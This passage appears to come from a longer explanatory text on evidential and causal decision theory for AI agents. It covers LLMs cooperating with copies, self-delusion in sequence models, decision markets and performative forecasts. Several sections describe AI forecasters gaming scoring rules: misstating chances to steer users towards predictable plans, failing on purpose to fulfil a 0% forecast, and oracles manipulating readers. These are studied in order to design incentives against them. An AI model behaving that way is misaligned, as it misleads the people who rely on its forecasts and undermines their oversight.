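The case for evidential decision theory (EDT) is strongest when an agent's plan depends on what copies of itself will do. Suppose 50 copies of an agent each need to run a heavy job overnight on a server that can handle 20. According to its log, the server has been idle at 3 a.m. every night this month, so an agent that relies on the log would be almost certain that a 3 a.m. start will work. But the other 49 copies have the same log and reason in the same way, so the agent's own choice is better evidence about tonight than the log is. If each copy chooses 3 a.m. with a probability of 60%, about 30 jobs will start at once and the plan will fail.

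The standard model of such situations is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each scores 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other player scores 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Yet two exact copies with identical inputs will make the same choice, so they score either 2 each or 1 each. If the other player is an inexact copy that matches the agent's choice with probability b and otherwise defects, the agent's expected score is 2b for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Under EDT, the agent should cooperate when b is above 50%.

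In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reason this way. They gave nine models a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

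| Model | Response as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From no cooperation at 0% to full cooperation, reached between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every level, even 100% |
| GPT-4o | Chose fairly randomly, with a slow rise in cooperation |

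The models' written reasoning suggests that they were not simply being kind. Another model checked it for 17 kinds of justification and found that the models' own gain mattered throughout, while the two players' joint welfare rarely came up. Arguments that similar players will choose alike became more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. Some models used the score as the probability that the other player would match their choice, as in the calculation above. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal decision theorist, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models favoured EDT more.

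The models were much worse at judging whether a score was evidence at all. Kundu and colleagues told five of them which test the score supposedly came from. The kind of test made little difference, even though some measured attitudes to decision theory and others everyday interests. When the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Gemini and Claude also responded to the random scores. Responding to them is a reference class error, because two players whose coin tosses match are no more likely than any others to make the same choice.

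Models also overrated their similarity to one another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the five models' answers differed so much that the models almost always defected when told how often they actually agreed. When they judged their similarity themselves, after reading each other's answers and reasoning, they rated it high and achieved about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating. The high ratings helped on average, but a model that cooperated with GPT-5.4 mini because it thought the two were alike could expect to get nothing, since GPT-5.4 mini had defected at every level of similarity.

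## The case for treating one's own choice as an intervention

GPT-5.4 mini defected even against a player described as identical to it, and causal decision theorists would defend that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a player's cooperation is a good sign that its twin will cooperate but doesn't affect what the twin does. On this view, an agent should aim for a good outcome rather than for signs of one.

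### The formula

Evidential decision theory weights each state of the world by P(S|A), its probability given the act. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested a different weight, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978:

U(A) = Σ_S P(A > S) × u(A,S)

Here A > S is the statement "if the agent took act A, S would be true", and u(A,S) is again how much the agent values the result. In Newcomb's problem, the million has the same probability under both acts, so the formula favours taking both boxes.

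This formula works only if there is a fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If nothing settles how the coin would land, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Both get probability zero, so the formula gives this terrible bet a value of zero, the same as declining it.

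Lewis's version of 1981 avoids the problem:

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × u(A,K)

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The account can include chances instead of definite outcomes. In 1999 James Joyce proposed a more general version, in which the agent asks how likely each possible world would be if it took the act. Gallow shows that, under some technical assumptions, all three formulas agree when it is settled what each act would lead to.

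The purchasing agent has two dependency hypotheses, one in which its rival is weak and one in which its rival is strong. Each is true on half of all days, so a policy of bidding every day wins 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of the time. With the same costs and winnings as before, the average bid is worth £1,000 rather than £2,800.

### Removing the usual causes of the act

The do-operator expresses the same idea in the language of statistics. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Causal Machine Learning* with a farmer's sprinkler that runs longer in some seasons than in others. The joint probability of season, rain, sprinkler and slippery pavement is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. Setting the timer by hand removes the factor that links the sprinkler to the season and leaves the other factors unchanged.

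The same deletion accounts for the gap between the agent's two estimates. If r is the rival's strength, then:

- P(win|bid) = Σ_r P(win|bid,r) × P(r|bid) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%
- P(win|do(bid)) = Σ_r P(win|bid,r) × P(r) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50%

The rival's strength is the confounder. The rival was weak on 80% of the days when the agent bid but is weak on only 50% of all days, so the two lines give different weights to the same chances of beating each kind of rival.

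The agent could not work out the 50% from its wins and losses alone. If the reading were worthless and a bid won 68% of the time against any rival, the agent would still have won about 68 of its 100 bids, but bidding every day would also win 68% of the time. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs to know how often it won against each kind of rival and how common each kind is. A log of its readings would not be enough, because it has never bid after a "strong" reading.

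In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes a view on which an agent's choice is an intervention, a new cause that comes from outside the system and overrides whatever usually produces the act. A choice from outside the system is not evidence about hidden factors. An agent that sees its choices this way can therefore follow the evidentialist's advice, picking the option that is the best evidence of a good outcome, and still choose what causal decision theory recommends.

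However, an AI agent's training and inputs cause its choices. Treating a choice as an intervention gives the right estimate only if the agent has already taken into account any information those causes carry about the outcome.

Causal decision theorists also disagree about agents that already have evidence of how their choice will turn out. In one of Stern's examples, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle has told a would-be smoker that their lungs will blacken. On Lewis's version of the theory, the person may as well smoke, because the outcome is already settled. On Sobel's version, they have a reason to abstain, because smoking would still raise the chance of cancer.

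### Models that take their own output as evidence

A sequence model is a program that predicts the next item in a sequence, such as the next word in a text. It can also act by doing whatever it predicts an expert would do next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* how this can go wrong even if the model predicts perfectly.

Their simplest example is a game with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. The model learns from many recorded games, but the recordings do not include what the expert was told.

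The model predicts well when it only observes the expert. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own pick as if the expert had made it. In the training data, the expert always found a prize in the box they opened, so the model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, although the true chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

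The error comes from a single term. Let θ be the hidden arrangement, a the action and o what the model then observes. The model can update its beliefs about θ in two ways:

- P(θ|a,o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a|θ) × P(o|θ,a)
- P(θ|do(a),o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o|θ,a)

The first formula includes P(a|θ), the probability that the expert would take this action in this situation. The expert knew θ, so the expert's action is evidence about it. The second formula omits this term, since the model's own action is not evidence about θ when the model chose it without access to θ. A model that uses the second formula still updates on the results of its actions, but not on the fact that it took them.

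In a longer game, the model chooses among five slot machines for 20 rounds. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model tries machine 3 first and wins nothing, its confidence that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to about 8% under the second formula. It rises to 33% under the first formula, because the model treats its own choice as if an expert had made it, and this supposed evidence outweighs the loss.

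Ortega and colleagues ran the game three times with each formula. With the first formula, the model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, and in one of those it chose that machine in 19 of the 20 rounds. With the second formula, it chose the best machine almost every time by the end of each run. Six runs are only an illustration, but the formulas predict this pattern.

A language model's context mixes its own words with other people's. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper. The guess then becomes part of the context. In the model's training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. An agent that writes "this approach should work" at the top of its plan could mislead itself in the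 same way.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is a form of training they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do and then acts. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training uses this answer to correct the model's prediction. The model's own action is never used as an example of what an expert does. For observations, the training is ordinary and corrects the model's predictions using what actually happens.

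This requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is present throughout training. Recordings are not enough. If the model opens a box that the recorded expert left shut, the recording does not show what was inside, and a different recording may come from a game with the prize elsewhere. In 2021, training such a model from recordings alone was an open problem.

Ortega and colleagues also note that the delusion arises only when there is a hidden confounder. If the model can observe where the prize is, both formulas give the same forecast. If its observations reveal nearly everything about the task, the difference is negligible.

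### What later work found

Douglas and colleagues found that a model can largely unlearn the delusion without an expert, by training on the results of its own actions. They used a game in which the player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. The recorded experts knew the full code, so the lock always opened once they had set the last five switches. A model trained on these recordings predicted that the lock would open even when it was guessing the code.

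The researchers measured the gap between the model's forecast that the lock would open and the true probability. After further training on the model's own attempts, including the failures, the gap fell from 1.386 to 0.177, where zero means no delusion. The model had become much better at forecasting whether it would open the padlock, though its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

A related error concerns the model's future actions. In a card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose later, and any other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond, because most of them choose a heart in a later round.

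A model trained on random players and asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and win. This is a reference class error, because the model judges its own plan by the record of players who would not have carried it out. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining the model on its own successful games removes the error in the long run. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model moving first against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half.

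The 2021 warning therefore applies best to models that have only learned to predict other people's behaviour. Developers now routinely train agents on their own actions with reinforcement learning, which should reduce both errors. But these experiments used small models and simple games, and they do not show how much of either error remains in a large language model, especially on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

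### Decision markets

People face the same problem when they use betting markets to make decisions. The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. His *Conditional Markets* gives the example of a government deciding whether to move troops. Traders bet on the chance of war if the troops move and on the chance of war if they don't, and the government compares the two prices. Bets on the option the government doesn't choose are cancelled, and traders get their money back.

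Such prices estimate P(O|A), but the government wants to know what its decision would cause. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives that name to any difference between the two that arises from how the decision is made. His example is a board considering whether to dismiss its chief executive.

Suppose there are two possibilities, which traders think equally likely. In the first, a share will be worth $150 if the chief executive stays and $140 if not. In the second, it will be worth $80 if the chief executive stays and $100 if not. On average, dismissal is better, by $120 to $115. But the board knows which possibility is real, so it will keep the chief executive in the first case and dismiss them in the second. Traders should therefore price a share at $150 if the chief executive stays and $100 if not. Anyone who reads those prices as the effects of the decision will conclude that dismissal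 cuts the company's value by a third.

Hanson considers his own example a worst case and thinks such reversals are rare. In 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued that the flaw is fundamental, because a conditional market shows a correlation and nothing in its design turns that correlation into a causal estimate.

Dynomight's main example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Each coin has a market in contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the markets close, the coin with the higher price is flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. A day before the close, everyone learns whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails.

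Coin A is the better choice for anyone who has to choose now, but traders should pay more for coin B. If B turns out to always land heads, its price rises, it is flipped, and each contract pays $1. If B turns out to always land tails, its price collapses, coin A is flipped instead, and buyers of B get their money back. A trader who pays 90 cents for B therefore gains 10 cents 59% of the time and otherwise breaks even.

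Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction market site Manifold, ran this market. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, the price of coin B soon rose to 90%. The article accepts the result but calls the set-up artificial, because real decision-makers rarely know the exact odds or that the crucial fact will come out just before they decide. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a real problem for elections but not a reason to abolish them.

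The newsletter also describes a more favourable test, in which the market chose moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat a human player 4–3. This is weak evidence, since a random player would win such a match about half the time.

The prices in Bailey's market would have been sound by the close, when everyone knew what coin B was. Dynomight therefore proposed a second version in which prices can still be wrong at the close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close at once and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns what coin B is. Until one of these happens, a fair price for coin B is about 74 cents. If the markets close first, coin B is chosen because it has the higher price, although it is the worse choice.

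In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, new information comes out, and then someone decides. To avoid that order, he recommends letting people who know what the decision-makers know trade, and telling traders just before a decision that it is coming. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he recommends a separate market at each possible time, with "wait" as a third option. He has also suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market approves.

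Hanson's other recommendation is to let the market decide, so that nobody acts on information that the prices lack. Critics replied in 2026 that this does not remove the problem, because traders have private information too. Suppose a company lets a market decide whether to build a lavish headquarters, which would lower the value of a share by $2. Without the building, a share will be worth $100 in a good year and $60 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. If traders expect the market to approve the building 80% of the time when a good year is coming and 20% of the time when a bad one is, a share is worth $90 given approval and $68 given rejection. These prices make the building look worthwhile even though it lowers the share's value, and a trader who priced only the building's effect would lose money.

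This argument is strongest while traders still know things that the prices do not reflect. If everyone can see the final prices at the moment of decision, and those prices alone determine the decision, traders learn nothing new from an approval. Hanson's remedy would then work, provided that the prices reflected everything traders knew. He has said he hopes to study in the laboratory whether they would in practice.

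An AI agent can misread its own forecasts in the same way. Suppose plan A works 60% of the time and plan B works 59% of the time, and a dry run would show for certain whether B will work. An agent that intends to do the dry run can correctly predict that B will succeed if it goes ahead with B, because it would drop B if the dry run failed. But if someone launches B without the dry run because of that forecast, B has only a 59% chance of success. The best course is to test B and fall back on A if the dry run fails, which succeeds 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 84% of the time.

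### When the two estimates agree

Evidentialists can accept most of this. If an agent calculates P(O|A) from everything it knows, as they say it should, the result will often equal P(O|do(A)). The condition for this is exact. If E is all the agent's evidence and K covers everything relevant that the act cannot influence, the two estimates agree for certain when

P(K|A,E) = P(K|E)

In other words, once the agent has taken its evidence into account, it learns nothing more about K from finding out which act it will take. The tickle defence is an argument that this condition usually holds. The purchasing agent meets the condition in the first three rows of the table.

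| What the agent knows before it chooses | P(win\|bid) | P(win\|do(bid)) |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is "weak" | 68% | 68% |
| The reading is "strong" | 32% | 32% |
| It will bid on its owner's orders, whatever the reading | 50% | 50% |
| It bids only on "weak" readings, but it cannot see today's | 68% | 50% |

In the last row, the reading affects the agent's choice without being part of its evidence. Even this gap between the two estimates closes if the agent notices that it is about to bid before making its estimate. Its inclination to bid is then evidence, which causal decision theorists may use too. This evidence raises the probability that the rival is weak to 80%, so both estimates are 68%. An agent that ignored its inclination because it had learned to treat its own actions as interventions would be too pessimistic. Ignoring the inclination is right for a model that picks a box at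 random, but not for an agent whose choice reflects information that it can no longer see.

The estimates also differ when another party has predicted the agent's choice, or when it reasons as the agent does. A causal agent facing another instance of itself can use their similarity to predict what the other will do, but it must use the same prediction for each option it considers. *causal decision theory*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in objecting that a causal decision theorist would advise a language model in this position to disregard the similarity.

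The disagreement is also narrower for whoever designs the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal decision theorists can accept that, before the predictor makes its prediction, it is rational to become the kind of person who takes one box, because that can affect what the predictor does. Similarly, a developer who trains a model shapes every copy of it, so even a causal estimate of the training's effects should include what all the copies will do.

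More evidence usually narrows the gap between the two estimates, but it can also widen it. Stern imagines a planet where two genes make people short. One also disposes them to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Someone who knows he is short probably has one gene or the other. If he doesn't smoke, he is less likely to have the smoking gene and so more likely to have the cancer gene. For him, not smoking is a sign of cancer, though it wouldn't be if he didn't know his height.

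An agent could be in this position because of how its owner selects its tasks. Suppose the owner calls on the purchasing agent only when the rival is weak or the owner is impatient, each independently true on half of all days. Impatient instructions lead the agent to bid, but it doesn't notice their tone. On the days when the owner calls, the rival is weak two times out of three, so bidding regardless of tone would win 60% of the time. But the agent's actual bids come on impatient days, when the rival is weak only half the time, so they win 50% of the time. If the agent could recognise the owner's impatience, the two estimates would agree again, at 50% on impatient days and 80% on the others.

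## Forecasts that change the choice or the outcome they describe

Every estimate so far has been for a bid that the agent makes. If the owner asks only whether the company will win Friday's contract, the agent must also allow for the possibility that it won't bid. The chance of an outcome O is an average over the acts open to the agent:

P(O) = Σ_A P(A) × P(O|A)

On a "weak" reading, a bid wins the contract 68% of the time, and the agent can't win without bidding. If the agent is 75% likely to bid, its chance of winning is 0.75 × 68% + 0.25 × 0% = 51%. But the 75% is the probability of an act the agent is still deciding on, and some philosophers hold that agents should not assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating about them.

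### The betting argument

Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz separates two versions of it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* On the weak version, a deliberating agent is never certain which option it will take. On the strong version, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, the agent assigns no probabilities to its options.

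The argument for the strong version starts from a common way of measuring belief. If someone would either buy or sell at £90 a bet that pays £200 if it rains, their probability of rain is the price divided by the payout, which is 90/200, or 45%.

Spohn argued in 1977 that this measure fails when people bet on their own acts. Suppose the purchasing agent would give up £4 of value by bidding, and someone offers it a wager that pays out if it bids. If the wager costs £10 and pays £15, the agent accepts, because the £5 it gains by then bidding is more than the £4 it gives up. If the wager costs £4 and pays £6, the gain is only £2, so it refuses. The ratio of cost to payout is two thirds in both cases. The agent's answer depends on the size of the gain, so no ratio can serve as its probability of bidding.

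Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from a case in which the measure does yield a probability. Suppose the agent prefers to bid, and the wager pays £100 if it does. The agent chooses both whether to bid and whether to take the wager, so it has four options. At any price below £100, its best option is to take the wager and bid, because it profits from doing what it already wanted to do. At £100 it breaks even. The fair price is therefore £100, which makes its probability of bidding 100%.

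Levi then applies his form of the weak version, which says that an act is not an option if the agent is certain it won't perform it. That leaves bidding as the only option, so a rule for choosing has nothing to rule out. The same would happen in every decision. Levi thinks rules of choice must sometimes rule something out, so he concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to their options while they are choosing.

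Spohn also argued, more simply, that these probabilities have no use, because an agent picks the act it values most, however likely it was to pick that act.

### Replies to the argument

Rabinowicz objects that willingness to do two things together does not imply willingness to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if at all unsure of swerving. Likewise, an agent that is unsure whether it will bid may refuse to pay £100 for the wager. Levi answers that bidding with the wager is a single option under the agent's control, so no such doubt can arise.

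Rabinowicz concedes that if probabilities simply are betting rates, a deliberating agent has none for its options. But he thinks the problem lies in using bets to measure probabilities, because offering the wager gives the agent a new reason to bid and so changes the probability that the wager was supposed to reveal. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, makes the same point about sleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying. That effect does not show that he now has no probability for falling asleep tonight.

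The reply is convincing, and Rabinowicz describes a wager that interferes less with the agent's choice. The agent commits to trade a wager on its own act at a set price before it learns whether it will be the buyer or the seller. Because it doesn't know its side, the commitment gives it no motive to perform the act or avoid it. If it judges the commitment by the worst case, it will accept only when the ratio of price to prize equals its probability of acting.

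Hájek also denies that certainty leaves an agent with only one option. An agent can be certain that it will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational. It deliberates to find out, and until it finishes, several options remain possible.

Rabinowicz suggests that forecasting its own choices can save an agent effort, because it can give less thought to options it is unlikely to take. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, argues that agents' beliefs about their own decisions help cause their actions and make themselves true, but do not help justify those actions. An agent should not infer that it ought to bid from the forecast that it probably will.

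Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the original view but think much of the dispute is about words. They compare a deliberating agent to an airport arrivals board during an update. The old arrival time may still be on record, but travellers should wait for the new one. The deeper reason they give for the gap is that a guest deciding whether to order toast answers "Will you have toast?" by making the decision, rather than by studying evidence about their own habits.

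A companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), describes a hypothetical person whose phone predicts what its owner will do. The person and the phone together have probabilities for the person's acts even while the person is deciding, so whether an agent can have such probabilities while deciding depends partly on what counts as the agent. A developer could similarly build an AI agent with a separate model that predicts its choices.

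Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, compares two would-be marathon runners. One has kept 30% of past exercise resolutions, and the other has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. Vavova argues that the first runner should not treat the 30% like the odds of a lottery, because whether to keep training is up to the runner. The record is still a reason to arrange support, but treating failure as inevitable could bring it about. This is good advice for someone deciding what to do. An AI agent with a poor record of carrying out its plans, whose owner wants a forecast to plan around, is closer to the bookmaker's position. It should not raise its estimate just because success is up to it.

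### Estimates for each option

The dispute matters less for forecasting than it may seem, because both sides allow estimates conditional on each option. The purchasing agent can report a 68% chance of winning if it bids and no chance if it doesn't. Frank Ramsey observed in 1929 that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. This requires treating conditional probabilities as basic, because the usual definition of P(O|A) divides P(O and A) by P(A) and can't be applied if P(A) does not exist.

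On the strong version of the view, an agent that has no probability of bidding also has none for anything that depends on whether it bids, including whether the company wins the contract. Hájek counts this against the view. In practice, the agent can estimate the chance of winning under each option and let someone else supply the probability that it bids. An owner who thinks the agent is 75% likely to bid can then work out the 51% chance of winning.

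Reporting a forecast can still change what happens. An owner who reads that a bid has a 68% chance of winning may order the agent to bid, and people may change how much they help with a plan once they know how likely it is to succeed.

### Forecasts that remain true once people react

Suppose an agent must finish a software release by Friday and tells a manager its chance of success, f. The manager sends more help when the forecast is lower, so the true chance is 0.9 − 0.5f. If the agent states 90%, it gets little help and its true chance is 45%. If it then states 45%, more help arrives and the chance rises to 67.5%. Either forecast becomes wrong once the manager has read it.

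Only a forecast of 60% stays accurate once the agent states it, because the true chance is then 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 60%. This is the self-consistent forecast, also called a fixed point.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, as Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so if the true chance changes without jumps as the forecast rises, at least one forecast must equal the true chance. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to any finite number of outcomes.

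The result can fail if people's reactions change abruptly at some forecast. Suppose the true chance is 80% if the manager sends a whole team and 30% if the manager sends nobody, and the manager sends the team only when the forecast is below 50%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

If each one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by less than a point, only one forecast is self-consistent, and the agent can find it by repeated revision. If it starts at 90%, its next forecasts would be 45%, 67.5%, 56.3%, 61.9% and so on, approaching 60%. But the agent needs to know how the manager reacts, or test several forecasts. The reader could also be an opponent who uses a risk estimate to defeat the plan.

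### Why a reward for accuracy can produce a wrong forecast

It might seem that a forecaster who wants the best Brier score would choose the self-consistent forecast. In the release example, it would not. If p is the true chance once the manager has reacted, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the score that even a perfectly informed forecaster would expect, because the outcome is uncertain. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong chance. Normally the forecaster controls only the second term, so reporting honestly gives the best expected score. Here the forecast also changes p, which changes the first term.

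| Stated forecast | True chance | p(1 − p) | (f − p)² | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| 57.5% | 61.25% | 0.2373 | 0.0014 | 0.2388 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.0225 | 0.2500 |

Stating 57.5% gives the lowest expected score, although the true chance is then 61.25%. Understating the chance brings in more help, which makes success more certain and so easier to predict. The added certainty lowers the expected score slightly more than the inaccurate forecast raises it.

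The error is small here, but it can be much larger when a forecast reinforces itself. Suppose a confident forecast encourages the team, so the true chance is 0.3 + 0.5f. The self-consistent forecast is again 60%, with an expected score of 0.24. But the forecaster does best by stating 100%, which raises the true chance to 80% and improves the expected score to 0.20. Rewarding accuracy has then produced a forecast 20 points too high.

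In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast performative if it can influence the outcome it describes. They prove that for every proper scoring rule under which no other answer ties with the honest one, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

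They also limit how large the error can be. With the Brier score and two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance is at most the forecast's distance from 50% times the strength of its influence. In the release example, the forecast is 7.5 points from 50% and the influence is 0.5, so the gap can be at most 3.75 points, which is the actual gap. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

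When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, but the stakes then have to vary enormously with the probability forecast. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near one probability and cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

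Oesterheld and colleagues find that a better solution is to change how the forecaster learns. If each revision only moves the forecast closer to the true chance, with that chance held fixed, the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the outcome. The revisions from 90% towards 60% worked this way. Training a model to match recorded outcomes can have the same effect, but isn't guaranteed to. Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model might still learn to search for whichever answer will score best, or start doing so once it is in use and can affect events.

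An agent that carries out the plan it forecasts can earn a perfect Brier score by stating a 0% chance of success and then failing on purpose. A developer who rewards accurate self-estimates must therefore also give the agent a reason to succeed.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another remedy is to reward the forecaster only when its forecast could not have influenced anyone. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, and call the design a counterfactual oracle. On a few randomly chosen occasions, an automated process hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. On all other occasions, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke were mainly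 concerned that a powerful oracle might use its answers to manipulate people, and this design removes the reward for doing so.

In one experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. With training, the network's error fell to zero for the forecasts that nobody read, but not for the others. For example, if a company would have made a profit of 6 without a forecast, the trained network forecasts 6. Once investors and customers read that forecast, the company makes 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would have come true after being read, was 10.5.

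A counterfactual oracle's answer can mislead anyone who acts on it. Suppose the software release has a 70% chance of being on time if the manager sees no forecast. The oracle would answer 70%, but after reading that, the manager would send less help, and the chance would fall to 55%. Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes that nobody reads it, and anyone who has read it knows that is false. The design also doesn't suit an agent that uses a forecast to choose its own plan, since the agent always reads the forecast.

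The method is also limited to questions whose answers the automatic system can check. A question about whether a treatment works is therefore useful only if someone gives the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. People cannot put the same question to a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people have read the second answer.

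### Forecasters that compete

Instead of hiding the forecast, a user can ask for a separate forecast for each possible response to it. The manager could ask for the chance of an on-time release with two extra people and the chance with none. Each forecast already assumes a response, so it cannot change the outcome it describes by influencing that response.

But the forecaster can now influence which option the user picks. Hudson repeats an example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which can be adapted to plans. Suppose plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B 25% of the time, and the user will pick whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the user picks A and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If it instead gives A a 20% chance and B an honest 25%, the user picks B and the expected score improves to 0.1875. The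 user never tries A, so the false forecast is never tested. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is one forecaster and the user always picks the option with the best forecast.

Hudson shows that competition can prevent a forecaster from steering the user towards a more predictable plan. Two forecasters make predictions for every plan, and each one's reward is its own accuracy minus the other's. Steering then doesn't raise a forecaster's reward, because a more predictable plan makes the task easier for both. The user also needs a rule for disagreements, such as believing the higher forecast for each plan. If one forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance and the other honestly gives it 50%, the user picks A. The liar then expects a Brier score of 0.34, which is worse than its rival's 0.25.

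Hudson proves that under this arrangement, whenever neither forecaster could gain by changing its answers, the user picks the best plan and both forecasts for that plan are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all forecasters and outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the user towards predictable actions, and their accuracy across all actions fell. Models trained to compete kept improving, and so did the user's results.

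The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If two copies of a model share a mistaken belief, they tie, and the competition does not expose the mistake. Forecasts for plans the user rejects may also be wrong, as long as they don't make those plans look best. The options must also be specific. Hudson's example is a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. A forecaster could predict that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant, lead them to order something cheap there, and so make the prediction come true.

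### Several self-fulfilling forecasts

An event can have more than one self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that uses an AI to forecast the chance of a bank run. Readers are more likely to withdraw their money when the forecast is high. In this example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be correct.

If the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to match how readers reacted to the last one, the final forecast depends on the first. Starting at 50% leads to 10%, and starting at 70% leads to 90%. The 60% forecast is a tipping point, which holds only if the newspaper states it exactly. The bank probably survives after a forecast of 10% and probably fails after one of 90%, but the Brier score is no help in choosing between them because both, if honest, have an expected score of 0.09.

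Heitzig argues that whatever picks among such forecasts is in effect making a decision, and that a capable system could learn to use this freedom to bring about outcomes it prefers. He proposes to remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule. The oracle reports the smallest set C for which

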